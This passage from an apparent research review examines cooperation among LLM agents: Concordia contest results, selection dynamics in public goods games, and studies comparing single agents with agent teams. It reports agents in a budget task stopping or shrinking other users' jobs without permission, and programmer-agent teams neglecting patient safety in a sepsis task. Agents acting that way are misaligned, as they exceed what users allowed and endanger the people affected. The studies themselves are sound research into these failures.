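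The Concordia Contest tested agents that were strangers to each other in richer settings, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that 25 teams built agents around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and that the organisers tested them on unseen scenarios. The average score was 0.43 out of 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 is small and dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Several entrants reported much better results on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to those scenarios.

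### Selection among models and users

People who use AI agents may copy whichever model and instructions work well for others. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by asking models to write their strategies as computer programs, which can play in large groups without further calls to the model. Each model wrote hundreds of programs under a collective instruction and hundreds under an exploitative one. The programs played 20 rounds of a public goods game, a collective-risk game or a game with a shared resource that can run out.

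Newer models tended to produce worse group outcomes than older ones when told to put individual gain first, perhaps partly because they follow the instruction better. Mistral 7b wrote nearly the same programs under both instructions, so the groups it produced when told to exploit others weren't especially exploitative. The programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed most between the two instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more selfish by disposition.

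In the simulation of user choice, each user compares payoffs with another user picked at random and tends to copy that user's model and instruction if that user earned more. The table gives long-run averages from a later version of the study, which used three models and called the second instruction "selfish". Welfare is a percentage of the best possible.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
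|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Larger groups did worse in every game, as the multilevel selection models predict. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helps in small groups because some happen to contain only collective users and earn more than the rest. If half of all users are collective and groups form at random, about one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but a group of 64 almost never will be.

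That can't be the whole explanation, at least for the public goods game. Its multiplier is 2, so a contributed unit returns 1/2 to the contributor in a group of four and 1/32 in a group of 64. A user that always contributes therefore earns less on average than one that never does, even in small groups. Cooperation in groups of four probably also depends on programs that respond to what the other players did, and these programs have more influence when each player is a quarter of the group.

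Huynh and colleagues varied the population size and kept groups at six players. They used the payoffs from their games to simulate selection among the five models. When the whole population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its partners. At p = 0.9, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its share, when risk was moderate or high.

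Cooperation fell when groups grew, and rose when the population grew but group size stayed fixed. Traulsen and Nowak's rule, b/c > 1 + n/m, predicts both changes because it depends on group size (n) relative to the number of groups (m). The simulations match the rule only in direction, since neither copies whole groups. Huynh and colleagues' result also changed under weak selection or when they left out one of the leading models.

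Two other studies found that cooperation lasted. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a cooperative bias persisted under selection in a population of 12, and notes the tension with the results for large groups. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation persisted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents on networks, though its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. Both studies used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can withhold cooperation from a defecting partner alone, whereas withholding a contribution in a 64-player public goods game punishes everyone. The number of players in each game may therefore explain the disagreement better than the size of the population.

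Selection can also strengthen cooperation if the rules already reward it. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population shifting towards the models with the highest payoffs, average payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any special rule, but rose to at least 0.99 with repeated play, mediators or contracts. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues that evolved prompts. Selection on individual results led to defection, while selection on group results kept the prompts prosocial. This experiment selected between groups, unlike the team tournament with language models.

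### One agent for everyone or one for each user

How a system divides work among agents can matter as much as each agent's goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Task | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
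|---|---|---|
| Sharing an overnight computing budget | 64 / 30 | 32 / 12 |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92 / 81 | 93 / 78 |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic | 84 / 71 | 74 / 65 |

In a fourth task, which involved group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

The single agent sees every request and makes every decision, so it differs from the team in information and coordination as well as in goal. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of collective rewards (F = 1, the single agent) versus individual rewards (F = 0, the team). The results of several remedies suggest that selfishness was not the main problem. In the code task, Opus 5 teams did about as well as the best teams with a leader once every agent knew which changes mattered most. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients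 the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5 teams to 95 per cent, above the single agent. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but the message often hadn't yet appeared in its context. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent for trying again.

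Restraint didn't always help the group. In the budget task, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent, which Paliskara and colleagues link to lower scores. Adding a leader without jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

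Agents can hold back even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a manager agent with eight programmer agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

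Teams using Claude Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

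Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They used another model to check the transcripts for whether agents tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that matched on these behaviours, the estimated difference was only 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap. This is a statistical association, and the labelling model had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

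Like lazy agents, each programmer does less for the common goal than it would alone. But lazy agents learn to do little when trained on a shared reward, whereas nobody trained this team or gave it a reward. The programmers did the work the manager assigned them, and mostly neglected work that nobody had been given.

These teams needed one agent to check their work as a whole. Better credit assignment would not have helped, because the agents weren't learning from the results. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team, and adding a written safety specification raised it by 32. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap. If developers trained such teams on a shared reward, both problems could occur together. To tell the problems apart, an experimenter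 would need to test the trained agents both alone and in the team.
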